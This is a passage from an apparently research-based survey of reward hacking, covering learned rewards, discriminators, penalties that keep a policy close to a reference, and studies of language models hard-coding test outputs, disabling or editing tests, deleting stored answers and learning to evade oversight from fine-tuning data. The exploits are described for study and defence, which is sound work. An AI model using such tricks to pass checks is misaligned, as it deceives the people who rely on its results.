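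They think this happens because a skilled agent produces mostly good clips, so the network learns little about how to get from bad behaviour to good. A new agent starts out behaving badly, so it gets poor guidance. Expert demonstrations also consist mostly of good behaviour, so a reward inferred from them could have the same weakness, though this experiment did not test that. However, McKinney and colleagues cite work by Ni and colleagues in which new agents trained on rewards inferred from demonstrations matched the expert.

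In a simpler environment, the agent had to stay inside one of two connected rooms. The original agents rarely left that room, and single reward networks sometimes gave high rewards to places outside it. Many new agents pursued those rewards and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks solved the problem because their errors outside the room partly cancelled out. This may not work in harder tasks, since Xu and Denil's walker eventually exploited a group of networks even though its reward was the lowest of their predictions.

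### A reward that was right for the wrong reason

A learned reward, like a success classifier, can be accurate on its training data and still give high scores to states where the agent has achieved nothing.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, looked inside learned rewards for errors of this kind. They gave a network recordings of a trained expert and the correct reward at every step, rather than using preferences or inverse reinforcement learning. This is more information than demonstrations provide.

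In one grid world, the agent received a reward of 1 for covering a goal block, which appeared in one of two corners. The network's predictions closely matched the true reward. But when the team edited the images, they found that the predictions depended on whether any goal block was visible. An agent standing on the block hides it, so the absence of a visible block had always meant success. When the team removed the block, the network predicted a reward close to 1 although the agent had achieved nothing.

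This error did not lead to hacking in their tests. In a new version with two goal blocks, the network gave about 0 for reaching one of them and slightly negative rewards elsewhere, so agents still learned to reach a goal. Michaud and colleagues point out that if the world contained an object that deleted all the goal blocks, an agent trained on this reward would head for that object.

They also trained agents on frozen rewards in two Atari games. In Seaquest, the reward network relied mainly on the score display. The table gives the true returns, including those for versions where the display was removed after the network had learned from images that contained it.

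| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934.0 | 540.0 |

Agents trained on the learned rewards earned between 35 and 58 percent of the return that agents trained on the true reward did. In Seaquest, the share was higher with the display hidden, even though the network's output was much noisier. Inspecting a reward network can therefore reveal what it depends on, but doesn't reliably predict how an agent trained on it will behave.

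### Separating values from mistakes

Unlike the nearly optimal experts considered so far, people make systematic mistakes, so a program that infers their reward must also identify which of their actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a program can never do this from behaviour alone.

They describe a person as a reward function $R$ together with a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. The program observes only the resulting policy $\pi = p(R)$. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly that policy. In the toy race, at least four explanations fit a person who always races:

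| What the person values | How the person plans | What a competent, patient agent with those values does |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing | Well | Races |
| The game's points | Impatiently, with $\gamma = 0.7$ | Circles |
| Not finishing | By choosing the worst action | Circles |
| Nothing | By racing regardless of values | Anything |

The impatient player shows how this can lead to reward hacking. The recording seemed to rule out the game's points only because we assumed a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.7, racing is worth 7 and circling about 4.7, so an impatient person who cares about points will race. If a program infers those points and gives them to a patient agent as a reward, the agent will circle in the lagoon.

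More recordings would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the program knows what the person would do in every state. They also show that, without further assumptions, the possible loss is large. Suppose the true reward may be either $R$ or $-R$, and the return under each ranges from −1 to 1. A policy that earns $x$ under one earns $-x$ under the other, so in one of the two cases it falls short of the best possible return by at least 1, which is half the largest possible shortfall.

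Choosing the simplest explanation is unlikely to give the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Given a description of the policy, adding a reward of zero and a planner that always follows the policy takes very little extra code. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes little code. A realistic explanation requires more code because it has to specify, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what someone will pay for wine or chocolate.

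The first part of this argument is proven for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that realistic explanations are more complicated is a conjecture, which the paper supports with evidence about human biases and disagreements over what is rational. One could choose a programming language in which the realistic explanation is very short, but that would require already knowing the answer.

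The main reply is that inference can start from assumptions. People routinely judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which values are plausible and what counts as reasonable behaviour. A program could use some of the same assumptions. The maximum-entropy method already assumes that people choose better routes more often, but it goes wrong when someone repeats the same mistake.

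Other researchers have inferred specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with a person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a promising attempt to start from a nearly rational planner and adjust it to fit the person's systematic errors. These approaches narrow the range of explanations for the person's behavior, but a wrong assumption about how the person plans can still produce a wrong reward.

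The argument is much weaker when an agent only copies the expert in the same setting. An agent that matches all the relevant feature totals earns the expert's return whatever the expert values, so there is no need to separate the expert's values from the expert's mistakes. But the agent also repeats those mistakes, and it cannot do much better than the expert. By contrast, Ibarz and colleagues' agents surpassed human players at Pong and Enduro by maximising a learned reward.

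## Combining a score with resemblance to real examples: music accompaniment and language models

An agent can also train on two rewards at once, one for raising a score and one for resembling real examples. The first reward encourages the agent to improve, and the second discourages it from doing so in strange ways. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) tests this combination on live musical accompaniment, where a model plays chords along with a person's melody without knowing which notes will come next.

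### Accompanying a live melody

Time advances in sixteenth notes. At each step $t$, the model chooses a chord $y_t$ using only the melody $x$ and the chords from earlier steps:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x_{<t},\, y_{<t})$$

The team first trained the model to predict the chords in existing pop and folk songs. Models trained only this way cope badly with live playing, because published songs contain few wrong notes and the models don't learn to recover from them. The team therefore continued with reinforcement learning, using a *coherence reward* for chords that fit the melody. This reward was a scalar, but it came from several frozen networks that had learned from real songs which chords belong with which melody.

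Four hand-written penalties covered invalid output, long silences, stopping early and playing the same chord more than four times in a row. The model still hacked the coherence reward by repeating a few simple chords that scored well. One musician complained of an earlier system with a similar reward, "it just keeps giving me the same two chords". Alternating between two chords never triggers the repetition penalty. A penalty for drifting from a reference model did not prevent the problem either.

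### Adding a discriminator

Wu and colleagues then added a third reward from a discriminator, which estimates the probability $D(y)$ that a chord sequence came from a real song:

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{coherence}}(x,y) + R_{\text{rules}}(x,y) - \log\big(1 - D(y)\big)$$

The last term is the reward used in GAIL. The discriminator receives only the chords, so it can detect a dull accompaniment but not a mismatch with the melody, which the coherence reward has to catch. When the researchers also gave the discriminator the melody, the model's output became less varied and fitted the melody less well. They suspect that the discriminator had memorised training songs, much as Żołna and colleagues' discriminator memorised where the blocks were.

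If the discriminator learns too fast, it recognises everything the model plays as generated and its reward stops being informative, so training had two phases. For the first 200 of 1,000 steps, the program updated the discriminator once for every five updates of the model. After that, it updated the discriminator only when the adversarial reward averaged more than 1.0 over the last three steps (a $D$ of about 0.63), meaning that the discriminator was fairly often mistaking the model's output for real music. The discriminator received 40 updates in the first phase and only 27 in the second.

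The table gives the results for fixed melodies. Harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the current chord. Diversity is an estimate of how many distinct chord patterns the model produces. The unfamiliar songs came from a collection that the team kept out of training.

| Training | Harmony | Diversity | Harmony, unfamiliar songs | Diversity, unfamiliar songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
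| Supervised only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Coherence and rules | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Coherence, rules and discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. Over three training runs, the difference in diversity was much larger than the usual variation, but the small gain in harmony was less certain. With a different reinforcement learning algorithm, the discriminator raised diversity from 16.9 to 26.6. When the chord model played with a simulated partner that adapted to it, the discriminator raised harmony from 0.540 to 0.648 and more than doubled diversity.

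Twelve experienced musicians also played with three systems without knowing which was which. The system with the discriminator received the highest average ratings for harmony, speed of adaptation and the player's sense of control. Its lead over ReaLchords, the earlier system with a coherence reward, was statistically significant for speed and control. However, ReaLchords also lacked a bonus for varied output and had trained on only one of the three song collections, so the human trial supports the whole system but doesn't isolate the discriminator's contribution.

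The hand-written rules were still necessary with the discriminator in place. When the team removed them, the model hacked the other two rewards by producing chord sequences in an invalid format. Real songs never contain such sequences, so the discriminator should have been able to recognise them. The hack possibly worked because the adversarial reward cannot fall below zero, so an obvious fake only misses a bonus, which a high coherence score can offset. Restoring just the penalty for invalid output solved the problem.

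When the team doubled the weight of the discriminator's reward, harmony fell to 0.456, lower than without a discriminator. The team did not train a model on the discriminator's reward alone, so the experiment shows the effect of adding examples to a score but does not test whether examples could replace the score.

### Why staying close limits the damage

Laidlaw and colleagues' work on penalising changes in occupancy helps explain why resemblance can reduce hacking. They assume that the proxy $\tilde R$ and the true reward $R$ have a correlation of $r > 0$ over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Let $\Delta \tilde J$ and $\Delta J$ be the agent's improvements over the base policy in proxy and true reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

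$$\Delta J \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta \tilde J - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

Chi-squared ($\chi^2$) measures how far the agent's occupancy has moved from the base policy's. It is zero if the two occupancies are equal and grows quickly when the agent concentrates on something the base policy rarely does. If the base policy spends 1 percent of its time in some state and the agent spends 50 percent there, $\chi^2$ is at least 24.

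Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the agent has raised the proxy by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the theorem allows the true reward to have fallen by up to 0.25 standard deviations, and if $\chi^2$ is 25, by up to 2.5. The same proxy gain is therefore much weaker evidence of a true gain when the agent has moved further from the base policy. An agent can exploit the proxy's errors only by spending more time than the base policy where the proxy overstates the true reward, and $\chi^2$ limits how much more.

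The theorem doesn't cover an agent that goes where the base policy never goes. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* notes that the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad, because the correlation doesn't constrain it. It also trains agents directly against the worst true reward that the correlation allows. Its tighter bound raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.5 to 0.8 when $\chi^2$ is 1. In its experiments, agents trained this way did better in the worst case than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. Both methods still need an estimate of $r$.

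In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator to tell the agent's behaviour from the base policy's and use its output to calculate the penalty. The music system also uses a discriminator, but its reference is a collection of songs instead of another policy. The theorem does not directly apply to this system, because its discriminator ignores the melody and its reward is not a $\chi^2$ penalty.

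Staying close to a mediocre reference policy limits how much an agent can improve. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, the agent sets lockdown rules during a pandemic, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of its decisions. The true reward was −12.26 for the base policy and −29.57 for agents trained on the proxy without a penalty for departing from that policy. Agents trained with the best penalty reached −10.24, while agents trained on the true reward reached −2.65. The penalty prevented the hacking but achieved only about 21 percent of the improvement over the base policy that training on the true reward did. In the traffic simulation, it achieved 84 percent.

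The team also tested a language model, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Training without a penalty reduced the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with a $\chi^2$ penalty raised it to 16.94. A chatbot's whole answer counts as a single action in this setup, so penalising changes in actions is the same as penalising changes in occupancy.

### Aiming for the score that examples receive

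Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, changed the target instead of adding a penalty. Their program scores the model's answer $y$ and a human answer $y_d$ to the same prompt $x$, then rewards the model for getting the same score:

$$R_{\text{calibrated}}(x,y) = -\big(R(x,y) - R(x,y_d)\big)^2$$

If the human answer scores 2, an answer that scores 3 is as bad as one that scores 1. This is a matching objective, but it matches only the scores, not the text.

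In one test, a language model had to continue positive film reviews from their first few words. The reward was a small classifier's estimate of how positive the review was. A larger language model then judged whether each review was positive and whether it looked human-written.

| Training | Average reward | Judged positive | Judged natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Supervised, on human reviews | 1.58 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
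| Maximising the reward | 2.96 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Maximising, with a tuned penalty | 2.52 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Aiming for the human score | 1.97 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Human reviews | 2.01 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

The model trained to maximise the score hacked the classifier, scoring far above the human reviews with text that hardly ever looked natural. Aiming for the human score avoided this and still produced positive reviews. But a penalty for drifting from the original model worked at least as well once the team had found the right strength for it. Rita and colleagues' method avoids that search, which takes a lot of compute for large models.

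A model can match the score of real examples and still differ from them in ways the score doesn't measure. In another test, the reward was based on how probable a continuation of a Wikipedia article was under the original model. The maximising model repeated its prompt over and over. The calibrated model's average score was almost the same as that of human text (−1.94 compared with −1.95), but its naturalness was only 0.33, compared with 0.73 for the human text.

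In a summarisation task, the calibrated model's summaries matched the preference score of the human-approved summaries but averaged 138 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 40 for the human-approved ones. When the team added length as a second score to match, the average fell to 39.4. Someone first had to notice that length mattered, which resembles the weakness of Abbeel and Ng's feature totals.

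### Learning to reason from expert answers

Other methods have no separate score and learn the whole reward from examples. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes between language-model training methods that rely on checkers, preferences and demonstrations. Checkers work well for mathematics and programming, but nobody can write one that recognizes a good poem. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) use only questions and expert answers to train a model to reason.

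One language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic compares that answer with the expert's and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic receives a reward of 1 for picking correctly, while the policy receives 1 when the critic picks the policy's answer and 0.6 for a tie. Without the tie option, the critic would have to guess between equally good answers, which would make the policy's reward noisy.

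Updating the critic was not enough to prevent hacking. When the critic trained only on the policy's latest answers, it could no longer recognise earlier tricks, and the policy cycled through a fixed set of them. After about 300 steps, the critic's reward began to oscillate severely. Eventually the critic output a tie every time, and learning stopped.

Cai and colleagues therefore store all past answers and draw half of the critic's comparisons from them. On DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems, their smallest model reached an accuracy of 41.3 percent with the stored answers and 35.4 percent without them. The rewards still oscillated when the model learned to write poetry. An updated judge can therefore remain exploitable if it forgets old exploits as it learns new ones.

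### Longer answers to please a frozen discriminator

*Distillation* trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the behaviour of a stronger "teacher". It is called black-box distillation when the student can learn only from the teacher's text, as with a commercial model. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. Their discriminator gives each answer a score $D$ and learns by minimising

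$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_{\text{teacher}}) - D(y_{\text{student}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into a probability. This pushes the teacher's answers above the student's. The student then trains to raise its own score.

The team compared a frozen discriminator with one they kept updating. They trained the frozen one on answers from a fixed student, then stopped updating it and let the student train against it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. With the updated discriminator, the team saw no sign of reward hacking over thousands of steps.

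This is fairly direct evidence that updating the judge helps, and it agrees with Ibarz and colleagues' findings on learned rewards in Atari. But the student trained with the updated discriminator wrote more than its teacher. The largest student's answers averaged 322 tokens before training and 439 afterwards, while those of a student trained to copy the teacher's answers averaged 319. Ye and colleagues also chose which saved version of each model to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length. Updating the discriminator prevented the extreme exploit, but a milder bias toward long answers may have remained.

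A follow-up, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), shows that the discriminator's reward depends on which student answers it has trained against. The paper's method keeps some comparisons throughout training to make the reward more stable, while the student continues to learn from its latest answers. Cai and colleagues' store of past answers serves much the same purpose.

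### Whether closeness prevents improvement

An agent that copies its examples perfectly cannot improve on them, so resemblance would be much less useful if it prevented hacking only by limiting the agent's performance. The table compares task scores for the two adversarial methods. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. For poetry, GPT-5 compared each poem with one by a human poet, and for chat, GPT-4o scored the answers.

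| Task | Before training | Supervised copying | Adversarial training | Training with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, accuracy | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, largest model, accuracy | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, largest model, wins against the poet | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |
| Chat, largest student, score | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | – |

Adversarial training did better than supervised copying on every task, so aiming to resemble the examples did not prevent learning. One reason is that the critic compared only the final answers, so the model could find its own way of reaching them. On Countdown, it learned to try combinations, check the results and go back when they were wrong, which the model that copied the expert answers did not do.

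Training with a correct reward still worked better where one existed. The model trained with a checker was more accurate than the adversarial model, by 3.3 percentage points on Countdown and 8.7 points on DeepMath. But the adversarial model scored higher on Countdown, 75.0 percent to 71.0 percent, when the team let each model write several answers and chose among them in a tournament.

There is less evidence that these methods can surpass their examples. The poetry model lost most of its comparisons with human poets. The chat student scored slightly higher than its teacher's 51.7, but GPT-4o may have favoured the student's longer answers. The accompaniment model's chords fitted the melody much less often than those in real songs. Rita and colleagues' summaries show the clearest improvement over the examples. After the team calibrated both preference score and length, the judging model rated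 99% of the summaries as good and 96% as natural, compared with 94% and 80% of the examples used for training. The objective fixed only preference score and length, so the summaries could still improve in other ways.

The objection is therefore strongest when the reference is much worse than what the agent could achieve, as in the pandemic simulation. An agent that starts out worse than its examples can improve considerably before the need to resemble them limits it.

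## Language models trained on example tests and approved solutions

Programmers can specify a task to a language model by example in two simpler ways, without a discriminator like those that trained the poetry and chat models. They can list a few inputs with their correct outputs and reward the model when its program produces those outputs, but the model can earn this reward without solving the task. Or they can collect solutions they approve of and train the model to copy them. This leaves no reward to exploit, but the model can pick up bad habits from the solutions.

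### Two examples for two billion inputs

One problem on LeetCode, a website for practising programming, is to find the $n$th digit of the sequence 1, 2, 3, … 10, 11, … written out in a row. It comes with two examples: the third digit is 3 and the eleventh is 0. A program that returns 3 when $n$ is 3 and 0 for everything else passes both. Programmers call this *hard-coding* the answers. Because $n$ can be as large as two billion, the two examples cover almost none of the possible inputs.

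A success classifier can misjudge any image, including one of a finished task. A test never misjudges a listed example, because it compares outputs exactly, but it doesn't cover any other input. If the examples are pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, a program $f$ earns

$$r(f) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x_i) = y_i \text{ for every listed example} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is a borderline case of training from examples, because the designer supplies only examples but the model trains on a pass-or-fail scalar reward from a frozen judge. The model is trained to maximise that reward, which does not require its program to resemble a correct one, and a short list of examples is easy to memorise.

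### How hard-coding spreads

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, built a training environment in which hard-coding earns full reward. It contains 950 LeetCode problems of medium or high difficulty. Each has a few examples in the prompt and a full set of tests, typically dozens, that the model doesn't see. The reward is

$$r = 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{compiles}] + 3 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{passes the full tests or passes the visible examples}]$$

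A correct program normally passes the visible examples too, so in practice they decide the reward.

Deng and colleagues count a program as a hack only if it passes every visible example and none of the other tests, so a partly correct algorithm that happens to fit the examples doesn't count. This strict definition avoids counting ordinary mistakes as hacks, but it misses some obvious hacks. The digit program above returns 0 for almost every input, which is right roughly one time in ten. With 30 further tests, it has about a 4 percent chance of failing them all, so the definition would usually miss it. On a yes-or-no problem, it would miss a hard-coded program even more often.

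The researchers trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model, with ten runs each. Early on, most programs that passed only the examples were ordinary wrong algorithms, and clear hard-coding was much rarer. But hard-coding later came to dominate training. The paper calls hacking dominant once at least half of the sampled attempts show it. One hard-coded program recognised three specific grid sizes, returned a memorised answer for each and returned 0 for any other grid.

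Hard-coding probably won because the same trick works on every problem, whereas a wrong algorithm that fits one problem's examples is useless on the next. The training algorithm also amplifies rare successes. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem and reinforces it in proportion to

$$a = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem. All of them compile, but only one passes, and it does so by hard-coding. That attempt gets a score of 3.9. If eight other attempts also pass by solving the problem, the hard-coded one gets only 0.9. Training therefore reinforces hard-coding most strongly on problems that the model can't yet solve.

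Results from a second environment, where the model could earn the reward by supplying its own test function, fit this account. Hacking took over earlier when training went from easy problems to hard ones, possibly because honest solutions to the later, harder problems were too rare to compete with hacks. It also took over earlier when the model made more attempts per problem. If 1 percent of attempts contain a hack, a batch of 16 includes at least one about 15 percent of the time, and a batch of 64 about 47 percent.

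The wording of the prompt complicates the hard-coding result. The model received instructions to write "the most minimalist" code and to make its program pass the examples shown. The prompt also mentioned that the solution would be evaluated on correctness, but the instructions could still be read as requiring only that the code pass those examples. The result shows that reinforcement learning will amplify hard-coding when the prompt's wording favors it. It is weaker evidence about how often hard-coding would arise with a prompt that plainly requested a general solution.

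### Why more tests help

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies what a designer can learn from the record of such a training run. Even with the model's internal probabilities and gradients added to the prompts, answers and checker's verdicts, the record does not help identify which passing answers are correct. The checker gives a hard-coded program and a real solution the same verdict, so the record is equally consistent with either being correct. A designer needs information from outside the record, such as the result of running the program on new inputs.

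If the designer puts that information into the reward, the model has much less to exploit. *Steering RL Training* compared models trained with and without a loophole that let them overwrite the evaluation function. Models trained with the loophole hacked about 79 percent of the time, while models trained without it hacked about 0 percent of the time, the same as before training. Reinforcement learning on a programming reward therefore doesn't have to teach hacking.

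### Tests that contradict the task

The examples in the cases so far were true but incomplete, whereas the benchmark ImpossibleBench (Zhong et al., 2025) uses tests that are wrong. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes ImpossibleBench's programming tasks as deliberately impossible, so that any program that passes must have used an exploit. The pass rate is therefore the hacking rate, and an honest model should score zero.

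The design can't show whether a model would hack when an honest solution exists. It is also somewhat unclear what the model should do. If a user asks for a function that adds two numbers and supplies a test expecting 2 + 2 to give 5, the test is probably a mistake, but a model might take it as part of the request and follow it at the expense of the instruction to add.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, turned the idea into a training environment by making the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect. They trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, to pass these tests, which it could do by hard-coding the expected outputs or by ending the program before the tests ran. Some runs never learned either trick, but those that did were hacking about 100 percent of the time by the end of training. Because the prompt hinted at both tricks, the experiment shows how completely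 training can reinforce a known exploit but doesn't measure how readily a model finds one by itself.

### Two models with the same origin

The tasks in Thaman's benchmark, such as searching a large log file or building a data pipeline, have honest solutions but also natural opportunities for shortcuts. The benchmark counts six kinds of exploit, including tailoring a program to visible checks. Thaman tested 13 models, none of them among today's most capable.

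The most useful comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share the same architecture and initial training on text. V3 then received mainly supervised training, which means copying examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. The table shows how often these two models and four others used an exploit.

| Model | Later training, as Thaman classifies it | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
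|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mainly supervised | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | Reinforcement learning as one part of a broader process | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | Mainly reinforcement learning for reasoning | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reinforcement learning as one part of a broader process | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Reinforcement learning as one part of a broader process | 0.0% | 1.2% |

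The gap between the DeepSeek models is too large to be due to chance, and it appears in all four families of tasks. But the two models differ in everything that happened after their initial training. V3's supervised examples presumably included many of helpful and honest conduct, which R1-Zero was never trained on. We can't tell whether V3 hacks less because it learned to copy good examples or because it had less training to maximise a score.

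The second explanation is less convincing on its own because the two Claude models' training also included reinforcement learning, yet they used no exploits on the standard tasks. On the harder versions, where an honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, they used a few, and V3's exploit rate rose more than sixfold. Training mainly on examples therefore did not prevent V3 from using exploits, and its low rate on the standard tasks was partly due to how easy they were to solve honestly.

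### Deleting the answer

R1-Zero's most common exploits were faking or skipping required steps and tampering with the evaluation. Tampering can work no matter how many examples are used. In one often-told case, an evolutionary search tried to repair a faulty program by changing it at random and keeping the versions that did best on its tests. The tests compared each version's output with a correct answer stored in a file. One version deleted the file and produced no output, so the comparison found no difference and gave it a perfect score. Researchers mostly shared such stories informally until Lehman and colleagues published a collection in 2020, and Dharna and colleagues later wrote a sequel.

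The remedy is to keep the program away from the stored answer. Thaman tested such protections, including restricted file access and stricter checks between the agent and the grader. Together they reduced the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent across all the models, while the success rate barely changed (83.2 and 82.8 percent).

Hiding the tests prevents memorisation but doesn't remove every incentive to cheat. When Thaman joined tasks into longer chains, exploits rose sharply when the chains reached five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. Thaman suggests that agents take more shortcuts when they can't verify their own work.

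### Copying examples that contain hacks

A model trained only to copy approved solutions has no test to exploit. Its training minimises the difference between its answers and the examples, so if the examples contain hacks, reproducing them satisfies the objective.

According to Thaman, Taylor and colleagues deliberately trained models on a large set of examples of low-stakes reward hacking for their 2025 paper *School of Reward Hacks*. The models went on to hack in new settings, and in some cases they also behaved harmfully in ways unrelated to the examples.

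*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports figures from a similar experiment. After copying hacks on tasks where cheating would do minor harm, the model successfully hacked 78 percent of tasks where cheating would do serious harm, up from 28 percent. After another model copied hacks only from tasks without oversight, it successfully hacked 50 percent of tasks that required evading oversight, up from 23 percent. All the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the models did not have to generalise very far.

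The effect also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that after training on example exploits from about 750 programming problems, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models generalized this behavior to other problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

### When one example in eighty is a hack

Reviewers are unlikely to approve a whole set of hacks by accident, but they could miss a few. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen, with a task based on Countdown, the arithmetic game that Cai and colleagues used. The model receives the problem in one file and the test in another, and it can edit both. It can therefore pass the test by solving the problem, or by changing the problem or the test. The researchers can check separately whether the arithmetic is right.

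Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They then kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as developers commonly do. About 190 of these, or about 1.2 percent, were hacks. The filter could not have caught them, because the researchers define a hack as a solution that passes the test without solving the problem.

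Models trained to copy these solutions hardly ever hacked at first. Some began hacking when the researchers continued training them with reinforcement learning, using the test result as the reward. Two of the larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, ended up hacking more than 96 percent of the time. Neither learned to hack when trained with reinforcement learning without first copying the solutions. Llama 3.1-8B never learned to hack even after copying them, and two smaller models hacked less than 20 percent of the time.

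A rough calculation shows why the reward makes such a difference. Suppose an honest attempt passes the test 40 percent of the time and a cheating attempt always passes. Keeping only the passing attempts multiplies the odds of cheating by 2.5. If a model copies those attempts, makes new ones and repeats the process, cheating grows from 1.2 percent of attempts to more than half in five rounds. Copying a fixed set of solutions leaves the proportion at about 1.2 percent. Filtering solutions by a score is therefore a weak form of maximising that score, and it becomes a strong form when the cycle is repeated.

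In a further experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of copied solutions at 2,000 and made 5, 10 or 20 percent of them hacks. A smaller share of hacks delayed hacking in all three models they tested. In Qwen2.5-3B, the eventual hacking rate was also lower with the smallest share, at about 19 percent, than with the larger shares, at roughly half. In Llama 3.2-3B, the rate reached about 80 percent regardless of the share.

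The copied solutions may also have influenced which exploit the models used. Qwen2.5-7B, which had copied them, almost always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to one it could reach. The two models also differ in size, which could explain some or all of the difference.

### Correct answers that teach hacking

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a LessWrong post by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), describes a case in which removing every hack from the examples was not enough to prevent reward hacking.

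They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with the tests included in the prompt. One test in each problem was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that test's input as a special case. The experiment had three steps:

1. The model wrote solutions under an instruction to satisfy every test, adding special cases for any wrong ones if necessary. It hacked 28 percent of the time.
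2. The researchers removed every hack. They drew ten solutions per problem so that they could usually find an honest one, had a language model judge them, and inspected the results by hand. This left 146 honest solutions, each with the reasoning that led to it.
3. They trained the model to copy these solutions after deleting the instruction from the prompt.

A control model copied the same solutions with the instruction left in place. Both models then attempted new problems of the same kind. The control model hacked less than before training, as one would expect of a model that had copied only honest work. The model trained without the instruction hacked significantly more than before. The increase was nearly as large as in a model that had copied only hacks with the instruction left in. (One commenter objected to this last comparison, because keeping the instruction probably teaches a model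 to hack when told to, and so weakens the effect of copying hacks.)

The likeliest explanation is that the filter examined only the final programs, while training also copied the reasoning. For a prompt $x$, reasoning $z$ and program $a$, copying minimises

$$-\log \pi(z \mid x) - \log \pi(a \mid x, z)$$

The first term makes the model more likely to reason as the examples do. According to *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, 50 percent of the copied reasoning mentioned the tests, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them and 20 percent noted that a test was wrong. In one example, the model had to find the smallest of three numbers. It noticed that a test expected the wrong answer and considered working around this, but wrote the correct program. Such thoughts are a response to the instruction in the prompt, so when the model is trained on them without that instruction, it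 learns to have them unprompted.

The second term trains the model to finish honestly after such reasoning, so the two terms have opposing effects. The table shows how either effect could outweigh the other. The 32 percent comes from the experiment, and the other figures are invented.

| Model | Reasoning that aims to pass the tests | Hacks after such reasoning | Hacks after other reasoning | Hacks overall |
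|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely thinks about tests, before training | 10% | 50% | 1% | 5.9% |
| Often thinks about tests, before training | 60% | 60% | 1% | 36.4% |
| Either model, after training | 32% | 30% | 0.5% | 9.9% |

The first model hacks more after training, even though it has become more honest after each kind of reasoning. The second model hacks less than before. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. In every model, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it.

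### Other explanations

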